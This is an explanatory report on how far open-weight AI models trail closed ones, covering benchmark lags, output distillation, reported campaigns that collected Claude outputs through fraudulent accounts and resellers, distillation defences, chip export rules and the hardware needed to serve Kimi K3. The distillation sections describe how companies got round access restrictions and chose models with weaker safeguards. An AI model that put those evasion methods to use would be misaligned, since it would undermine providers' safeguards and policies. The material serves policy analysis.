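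Closed models are more reliable, at least on some tasks. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and V4 Pro 41 per cent on a test that hid several facts in a million tokens of text. It also reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 per cent of the time.

### Three months behind and 18 points apart

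On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. On the Intelligence Index, Tom's Hardware reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro, a difference of 18. The two indexes use different scales, so these differences can't be compared directly.

Fable 5 had already scored at least 323 on the Progress Index in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 368 in November, so closed models gained at most 45 points in five months, or about nine a month. At that pace, a 31-point lead equals about three and a half months, close to Raschka's 93 days.

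The gap in points measures how much better the best closed model is now, and the lag measures how long ago closed models passed the open-weight model's level. A new release can widen the gap in a day, but the lag cannot grow that fast. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, five days after K3.1 Pro's weights, it raised the closed frontier to 368 at once, while the lag went only from 64 days to 69.

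The Intelligence Index has also changed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index on 17 July and Fable 5 scored 60. In September, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which uses a different set of tests. The same K3 model then scored 44, and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53. The later comparison of K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 also reflects added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

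If Fable 5.1's score of 53 still applied in November, K3.1 Pro, at 47, would be six points below the model that Raschka considers its equal. Its lag on the Intelligence Index would then be at least 93 days by 3 December, and longer if an earlier closed model had already reached 47. It is uncertain whether the 53 still applied, because Artificial Analysis may have changed the tests again in the meantime.

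Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Someone designs a test to separate current models, developers improve their models until most score near the top, and everyone moves on to a harder test. In 2023 the important tests included school-level word problems and short programs. Once most models can do those, the gap in points between open and closed models shrinks towards zero, even if closed models are far ahead at something newer. The gap can reappear as soon as a new test is introduced.

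Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. In their account, each period begins when a closed lab introduces a new method, and other developers then work out how the method works and catch up.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

The strongest evidence for a narrowing gap comes from hacking tests. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months, while the two it tested in 2026 lagged by four to seven months. It used the same 70 narrow tasks for these comparisons. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI used a larger set of tasks and let the models use more tokens.

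Measured by the midpoints of the two ranges, the lag fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. NDTV quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, as saying that what took 10 months now takes four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". This overstates the fall, because he compares the longest lag from 2025 with the shortest from 2026. Barry's later figure of six to seven months comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign that the gap is about to close.

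Cloutier and colleagues also see a narrowing gap. They find that in each period, open-weight models caught up with the period's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous period. But three periods give only two such comparisons. Closed labs may also be well ahead of that first model by the time an open-weight model matches it, so catching up with it faster doesn't necessarily shorten the lag behind the current leader.

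Epoch AI's estimates of the average gap in general ability have hardly changed. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months and about seven ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months and eight points in early 2026. The 90 per cent interval for the eight-point gap is 7 to 11, so the small increase could be due to chance. Mozilla put the gap at five points on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, but that figure is for a single day, and Mozilla says the gap resets every release cycle.

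Raschka's figures for the lag at release have also risen and fallen. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and K3.1 Pro 64. The last three lags fall steadily, but the first was almost as short as the latest.

The gap looks different when measured in percentage points. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla's July edition put closed models' lead at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, close to zero after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 3.3 more recently. Raschka nevertheless puts R1 at 130 days behind when it was released. The two findings are compatible because closed models had passed R1's level months earlier but had improved little since then on Mozilla's benchmarks.

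Extrapolating the trend has worked badly. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a vendor blog post, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. In Mozilla's data, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and a small error in either doubling time would move the date a lot.

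On the evidence up to December 2026, the lag in general ability has stayed roughly steady at two to six months, dropping at each major open-weight release. The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 on AISI's tests. The gap in Intelligence Index points widened sharply in the autumn, partly because closed labs released better models and partly because the tests changed. Tom's Hardware may be right that limits on chips and distillation will lengthen the lag, but no measurement shows this yet.

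### The Chinese and American leaders

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models by a fair margin. On 3 December, the leading Chinese open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, had a score that closed models had passed 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months further behind, at 177 days. Ergo scored 14 points below K3.1 Pro and 45 below Fable 5.2.

The difference is smaller among models that people can run on their own computers. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and the American Inkling 2 Mini both score 20 on the Intelligence Index, although the Qwen model came out several months earlier.

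These figures roughly show how much the lag depends on each country's developers. If American developers had published no weights, K3.1 Pro would still have led on 3 December, and the lag would still have been 93 days. If Chinese developers had published none, the lag could have been up to 177 days, or somewhat less if a model from another country, such as one of Mistral's, scored between Ergo and K3.1 Pro. So an agreement covering only American open-weight developers would not have lengthened the lag in general ability.

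### Which measure suits which kind of restraint

Raschka's lags at release are the first figures to consider when deciding how long to hold back a generally capable model. They are the shortest measured, and so the most cautious basis for a delay meant to end before an open-weight match appears. They also show how much the lag varies between releases. K3.1 Pro's lag was shorter than DeepSeek-R1's 130 days, so a lab that planned around 130 days would still have been holding its model back when the open-weight match appeared.

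Epoch AI's average is more useful for an agreement that will last through several generations of models, because it covers the weeks between releases as well as the release days. Planners should use the full range of four to six months, not just the four-month figure, because the two ends differ only in how strictly Epoch defines a match.

AISI describes open-weight models' lag in hacking as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Its narrow tasks are the better guide to how long defenders have if the main threat is a person who uses a model for help with one part of an attack. Its cyber ranges are the better guide for attacks that a model carries out alone, which defenders probably have more time to prepare for.

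Mozilla's estimate comes closest to measuring a model's ability to work for hours without help, which matters for rules on using new models in AI research. The estimate needs independent confirmation before a regulator relies on it, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

Gaps in points are a poor guide to the length of a delay, but a better guide to competition than the lag is. A customer choosing between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 cares how much worse the cheaper model is at the work they need done, not when closed models passed its level. A wide gap in points therefore gives a closed lab some protection from losing customers while it waits, even if the lag is short.

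Amodei's figure of six to 12 months is suited to talks between governments, where the relative position of the two countries matters more than which models anyone can download. The nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware is a scenario for what tighter controls might achieve, so a lab that relied on it now could easily wait too long.

All the measured lags describe past models, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Parties to an agreement could avoid predicting the lag by ending a delay when an open-weight model reaches a set score on a chosen test. The test would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train for it.

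## How much open-weight progress depends on closed labs

A slowdown among closed labs would also slow open-weight developers if they owe most of their progress to those labs, but it would give them time to catch up if they owe it to their own work. *America First*, a newsletter essay written soon after *Pacing the Frontier* came out, points out a tension between two common views: that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down, and that Chinese labs keep up by copying American models. If copying explains most of the Chinese labs' progress, the United States might be able to slow AI everywhere without a treaty.

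### What followers take and what they supply

Open-weight developers take four main things from others:

- **Model outputs.** These are the raw material for output distillation.
- **Published methods.** Papers and technical reports describe how to build and train models. American labs benefit from this too, since *America First* notes that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now rely on.
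- **Proof that something works.** Once a closed lab shows that a new approach pays off, others can put their computing power into it without first testing the alternatives.
- **Chips.** The best training chips are American designs. For these, followers depend on chipmakers and export rules, so a slowdown among the labs would not affect the supply.

Followers do most of the engineering themselves. They also design their own model architectures, run their own reinforcement learning and supply much of their own data. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Both companies benefit if people believe these claims, but anyone who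 downloads Kimi K3 can directly examine its architecture, though not its training data.

### How output distillation works

Output distillation usually has four steps:

1. **Query.** The follower chooses a skill, such as programming, and sends a stronger "teacher" model a large number of prompts that call for it. It tries to get the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning shows how to reach them.
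2. **Filter.** It throws out wrong or badly written responses. It can run the code, compare answers with known solutions or have a model grade them. Z.ai used Claude itself for grading and cleaning, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).
3. **Train.** It adjusts its own "student" model to make the teacher's responses more probable. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …], where p is the probability the student gives to each token.
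4. **Improve by reinforcement learning.** The student attempts new tasks, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The teacher can still help by writing tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers for this purpose.

Labs also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They can train the new model to match the probability that the original model gives to every possible next token. A competitor sees only the text the original model produces, so it learns less from each response and needs more of them.

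Distillation takes less computing power than discovery because it skips most of the search. A lab that develops a new method has to run many experiments, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that these take a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning is also wasteful when a model is weak. A student model that solves a hard programming task once in 1,000 attempts needs about that many to produce one success to learn from, while a teacher that solves the task half the time needs about two. If the teacher's solutions raise the student's success rate to one in ten, the student then needs about ten attempts per success instead of 1,000.

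A student model trained only to imitate its teacher won't get far past it. Filtering out the teacher's wrong answers can make the student more reliable on tasks the teacher sometimes gets wrong. But if the teacher never solves a task, there are no correct answers to copy, and the lab training the student has to wait for a better teacher. Anthropic argued in July that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier but cannot help them catch up fully.

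A follower can go further than distillation alone allows by using reinforcement learning, which rewards its model for solving a task rather than for resembling a teacher model. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. But it would need a lot of its own computing power to overtake them all.

### The evidence that Chinese labs distil

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms.

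In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The table gives its minimum counts of exchanges. The counts cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies by how much they distil.

| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
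| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The newest outputs seem especially valuable to followers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the answers for training.

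The companies have said little in reply. In February, Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reported that CNN had asked all three for comment and that DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters in October or November. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, a narrower claim than denying that it collected Claude's answers. The Chinese government rejected the American accusations against Moonshot and said that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

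Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chips, so its account needs support from other sources. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, reports that three American developers disclosed such campaigns in February, and that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. The Reuters review is stronger evidence than a competitor's server logs because much of its material comes from Chinese developers themselves.

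The evidence is weaker for particular models. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers said the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. In the ten-day period Anthropic described, most of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models than Fable. Moonshot may well have trained K3 on Claude's answers, but Fable 5 probably contributed little.

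Counts of exchanges indicate demand for the outputs but don't measure how much followers gain from them. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation can help a lab a great deal with a skill it has no training pipeline for, but that most distillation is routine processing of existing data, which many models can do. The newsletter calls the likely effect of the campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure very mixed. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. Both claims could be true, since a lab can gain a lot in a few areas and still do most of the work itself.

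Training on the outputs takes little computing power compared with pretraining. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 300 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of a pretraining corpus of 30 trillion. Long coding sessions could make the average ten times higher, but the total would still be only 10 per cent of the corpus. The follower must still pretrain a good model first, and distillation does not reduce the computing power needed for that.

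### What happened after Anthropic tightened its defences

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning records move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract them, and penalises repeat offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Under a related change described in Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, new API accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around Claude's reasoning mid-conversation. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account.

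The 90 to 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited it and that distillers may have switched to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. A cut of that size could also still leave a lot of data. If the 190 million exchanges in the September disclosure had fallen by the same proportion, between 1.9 million and 19 million would remain. The upper end of that range is more than the roughly 16 million exchanges in the February campaigns, which Anthropic called "industrial-scale".

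Still, the defences seem to have slowed at least two developers. A Reuters report in The Business Times says that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Another unnamed source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, a lab's defences protect its own models, but developers can still distil other labs' models.

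Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, doesn't contradict this. Moonshot probably did most of the training before the October announcement and could have used data collected earlier. The first large models trained entirely after October will be a better test.

### How much chip limits slow open-weight labs

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor the United States could control to keep its lead in AI. He speaks for Anthropic, but the difference in chip supply is very large. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* estimated that China's Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

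Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by using American chips abroad. In May, Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this loophole, according to The Business Times. It requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with overseas computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it adds licensing requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the government will decide case by case, so the rule may be less strict in practice.

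Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. An unnamed person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all access to overseas computing capacity, which has not yet happened, could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to 12 or more and delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

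Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence for the effect of chip limits than some coverage suggests. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. Reuters attributes the missed November date partly to distillation safeguards and says the chip rule could cause a further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect too late in November to explain much of a delay that had already begun.

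Huawei's chips are the main alternative, but they are much slower. Tom's Hardware lists 2 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second) for Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT at 4-bit precision, against 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, which also has twice the memory. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt its chips and software, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Huawei systems could sustain long training runs at performance close to that of leading Western developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to outside restrictions.

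Chan also expects distillation defences to have an effect sooner than chip limits. The defences affect post-training, the stages after pretraining that refine a model for particular tasks, so they would soon slow smaller updates. Chip limits would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

### What Amazon's Ergo adds

Amazon faces no export controls, yet its Ergo model was 111 days further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Access to the best chips is therefore not enough to put an open-weight developer close to the frontier.

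Several explanations are possible. Moonshot may have a better team or architecture. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have. Or distilling closed models may have helped Moonshot but not Amazon. Most leading closed labs ban competitors from training on their models' outputs, and Amazon would be far easier to sue in an American court than a Chinese company using false accounts.

A slowdown would have different effects under these explanations. If distillation accounts for the 111-day difference, K3.1 Pro's short lag depends on the closed labs and would grow if they cut off the supply of model outputs. If Moonshot's own engineering accounts for it, a slowdown would give Moonshot a chance to catch up. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing how much computing power and what data went into each model. Ergo also provides little evidence of how far chip limits hold back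 Chinese labs, because Moonshot might have been even closer with unlimited chips.

### A model of dependence

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the leader and the follower each gain 15 points a year on some index, with the follower 5 points behind. The leader then halves its pace to 7.5 points a year. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that tracks the leader's. That part of the follower's progress also halves, while the rest continues at full speed.

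The follower now gains 15 × (1 − s/2) points a year, while the leader gains 7.5. The gap therefore shrinks by 7.5 × (1 − s) points a year, and the follower catches up after 8/(1 − s) months.

| Share that tracks the leader | Follower's new pace, points a year | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 months |
| Half | 11.25 | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 9.4 | 32 months |
| All | 7.5 | Never |

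Raising the share of progress that depends on closed labs from zero to half adds eight months, while raising it from half to three-quarters adds 16. A policy that relies on this dependence therefore needs the share to be high, and when the share is high, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the number of months added.

The model also assumes that the follower slows down immediately. A real distiller learns from AI models that are already public, so it would keep its old pace for a while. A follower that exactly repeated the leader's progress four months later would cut the gap from 5 points to 2.5 in the first four months. The gap would then stay at 2.5 points, so the follower would still never catch up.

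Chip limits can slow the follower, as dependence on the leader does. If they halved the part of the follower's progress that doesn't track the leader, the follower would gain 7.5 points a year whatever the value of s, and the gap would stop shrinking. If the forecast for Moonshot meant that its releases came half as often, each with the usual improvement, the effect would be roughly the same.

### How to measure the share

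*America First* proposes measuring how much of each non-American release derives from the public abilities of American models. It cites a rough estimate for Kimi K3 by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, but notes that Leech's confidence in it is unclear. The estimate is a guess and a poor basis for policy until someone backs it with measurements.

Researchers could measure the value of closed models' outputs directly by training two copies of the same model, one with distilled data and one without, and comparing their scores. This would probably overstate dependence on closed labs, because a lab that lost access to a teacher model would put some of the saved effort into other data. It would also miss whatever open-weight labs gain from seeing which methods work.

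A real slowdown would provide a better estimate of s. In the model above, if the leader halves its pace, s equals twice the proportional fall in the follower's pace. If the follower slows from 15 points a year to 12, a fall of 20 per cent, s is 0.4. Researchers could make this estimate only after the follower had learned what it could from existing models.

This became harder in autumn 2026, because Anthropic's defences and the new chip rule came less than six weeks apart. Comparing developers could help separate their effects. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Distillation defences are the more likely cause if all of them slow down by about the same amount, and the chip rule is more likely if Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more. The progress of American open-weight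 developers such as Amazon would show how fast models improve without either pressure.

### Pausing release or pausing training

A dependent follower loses different things depending on which activity the closed labs pause.

| What the follower uses | If closed labs pause release | If closed labs pause training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of public models | Still available | Still available |
| Outputs of the next model | Unavailable until release | Unavailable until the labs train and release it |
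| Proof that a new method works | Available if a lab announces its results | Delayed along with the training run |
| Chips and its own work | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A pause in release cuts off access to new models' outputs while the labs keep improving their models in private. Anthropic reports that every distillation campaign it found used publicly available models, and that it saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not publicly available. This kind of pause can therefore slow followers too. In the earlier example of a 90-day delay and a 64-day lag, a fully independent follower publishes an equally capable model on day 64. If the follower can't start catching up until the closed model comes out, it publishes on day 154.

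One lab can't achieve this alone if followers can learn from its competitors, as Moonshot has reportedly begun to do. Strong safeguards on a released model may have some of the same effect, at least for the abilities they cover. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy hacking abilities from Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which it judged to have weaker safeguards.

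A pause in training slows followers less than the leader at first, because followers can keep learning from every model already public. The lack of a newer model begins to hold them back only after they have learned most of what they can from the existing ones, and by then the leader has lost much of its lead.

### Whether American pacing alone could slow everyone

The case for the United States acting alone is strongest for a short pause in releases that all the leading American labs observe. Followers would lose access to new models to distil from, the American labs would keep their lead, and the pause wouldn't need China's consent. *America First* reaches a similar view but calls it speculation, and its author doesn't favour an immediate worldwide slowdown.

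The case is weaker for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, because dependence can fall during the slowdown. Followers have less to learn from the leader as they catch up, and a developer that can no longer collect the leader's outputs has a strong incentive to build its own data and training tasks. Followers with their own methods and enough chips could eventually keep improving after the American labs had slowed down. Dependence measured during a race would then overstate how much a long slowdown could hold them back.

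Chip limits matter more as the slowdown gets longer, since they restrict the part of followers' progress that doesn't depend on American models. Anthropic's *2028* estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by closing off both distillation and access to restricted chips. Anthropic advocates these measures, and the estimate depends on enforcement that has only just begun. A developer outside China with enough legal chips and little need for other models' outputs could still catch up with American labs that have slowed down.

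## What it takes to run a trillion-parameter model

Access to chips limits both who can train an open-weight model and who can run one. Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but a host has to keep all 1.56 terabytes (TB) of it in the memory of AI chips. The cost of each answer then depends mostly on how many users share those chips.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers for the model, and all but one have 896 experts each.

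A token reaches one of these layers as a list of numbers, x, and goes through four steps:

1. **Score.** A small network, the router, gives every expert i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for this token.
2. **Select.** The router picks 16 of the 896 experts, mainly by score.
3. **Process.** Each chosen expert computes its own output, Eᵢ(x). Two further "shared" experts process every token, whatever the router picks.
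4. **Combine.** The layer adds up the 16 outputs, weighting each by gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the 16 scores), and then adds the output of the shared experts.

The router selects experts separately for each token in every layer. The next token may need experts that this one didn't use, so a host has to keep all of them in memory. The memory a model needs therefore depends on its total number of parameters.

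The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic for each token. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters require about 208 billion operations per token. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 trillion operations, 27 times as many. Attention adds some work that grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's earlier model had 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), so Kimi K3 needs about three times as much memory and arithmetic.

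The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists dimensions in *Kimi K3*, a page of technical details, that allow a closer count of the model's weights. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or about 33 million weights. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold 2.72 trillion weights, about 97 per cent of the model. Of these, 49 billion are active for any one token. The other 55 billion active weights belong to parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts.

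### Memory for the weights

The memory a model's weights take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB.

Quantisation makes the model much smaller. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in the MXFP4 format, which stores each weight in 4 bits and so allows only 16 different values. To cover a wider range, each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale that multiplies them all. That averages 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, so the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.49 TB.

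The files are slightly larger than that because Moonshot left attention, the shared experts and a few other parts unquantised. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB). The routed experts take up 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, which leaves 115 GB, enough for 57 billion parameters at 16 bits. The total is 2.78 trillion parameters, which agrees with the 2.8 trillion on the model card.

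Rounding weights to 4 bits after training can make a model less accurate. Moonshot instead simulated the rounding during the later stages of training, so the model adapted to it. The published files already reflect most of the saving that quantisation can offer, so a host could not shrink them much further without losing some quality.

Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips have 288 GB of memory each, according to vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models. Six of them could hold Kimi K3's weights, with only 167 GB left over. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, sets the minimum at eight GB300s, which have 2,304 GB in total, 743 GB more than the weights take up. Eight of Nvidia's older B200s have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little for the weights alone, so a host needs 16.

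These minimums apply to the chips that vLLM recommends. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, which are older chips with 80 GB of memory each and aren't on vLLM's list. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the company started the software.

Some other large open-weight models need much less memory. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters. The table uses the measured size for Kimi K3 and estimates based on an assumed 4.25 bits per weight for the other two.

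| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Fewest 288 GB chips that hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | 6 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.58 TB | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.53 TB | 2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is between Kimi K3 and Ergo in size. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account of running the model, the small hosting company Umans AI reports that Kimi K3 has about 1.75 times as many parameters as V4 Pro. V4 Pro therefore has about 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 0.85 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter.

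In practice, hosts use more chips than the table suggests. NVIDIA's deployment guide *Kimi-K2.6* puts a later version of Kimi K2 on four B200s, which have 768 GB of memory in total. Models that fit on a single server or chip are a separate class, and most are considerably weaker.

### Loading a model and serving it

Once the weights fit in memory, the model can answer a question, but a host serving many people also needs memory for their conversations. The model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

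Kimi K3's design keeps this cache fairly small. In 69 of its 93 layers, the cache stays the same size however long the conversation gets. The other 24 layers store something for every token. On an eight-chip system running SGLang, a rival to vLLM, each chip stores about 54 megabytes per conversation plus 27 kilobytes per token, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A coding session of 150,000 tokens therefore takes up about 4.1 gigabytes per chip.

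In the simplest arrangement, all eight chips store the same per-token data. LMSYS found that eight GB300s set up this way had room for 1.5 million tokens, or ten sessions of about 150,000 tokens each. When the chips divided the tokens among themselves, they had room for 12.2 million, or about 81 sessions.

Umans AI ran into the same limit. Its first system, on 16 B200s, could safely handle only two coding agents at a time. With four or eight, the cache memory filled up and the agents stopped making progress. Dividing the model differently across the same chips made room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, but the chips' combined output never got much above 430 tokens a second. If all 150 sessions had been active at once, each would have received fewer than three tokens a second.

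This difference between loading and serving explains why published hardware requirements for Kimi K3 vary so much. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's report lists 64 or more accelerators (AI chips), while vLLM's minimum is eight GB300s. Mozilla's figure matches the recommendation in Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), which explains that the model runs more efficiently when fast links connect more chips.

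Runpod, another cloud company, recommends a server with eight B300 chips for evaluating the model and for light internal use. Hosts with more traffic can add copies of the model or spread one copy over more chips. CoreWeave uses at least eight chips per copy and fits up to nine copies into a rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA has published set-ups with 16 GB300s and with 48 GB200s.

### Why sharing the chips cuts the cost

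A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the active weights from memory. For Kimi K3 this is about 137 GB, made up of 111 GB for the unquantised parts that every token uses and 26 GB for the chosen experts. Each token takes 208 billion operations, or about 1.5 for each byte read. AI chips can do far more operations than that in the time it takes to read a byte, so with a single user they spend most of their time waiting for memory.

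When many people use the model at once, the chips can read a weight once and apply it to every token that needs it. In a model without experts, serving 16 users takes hardly more reading of weights than serving one. In a mixture-of-experts model, the saving is smaller when there are few users, because their tokens go to different experts. In Kimi K3, if tokens choose experts evenly and independently, n tokens use an average of 896 × [1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ] experts in each layer. The table shows the effect.

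| Requests at once | Experts in use per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 224 | 474 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,544 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1,558 GB | 1.5 GB |

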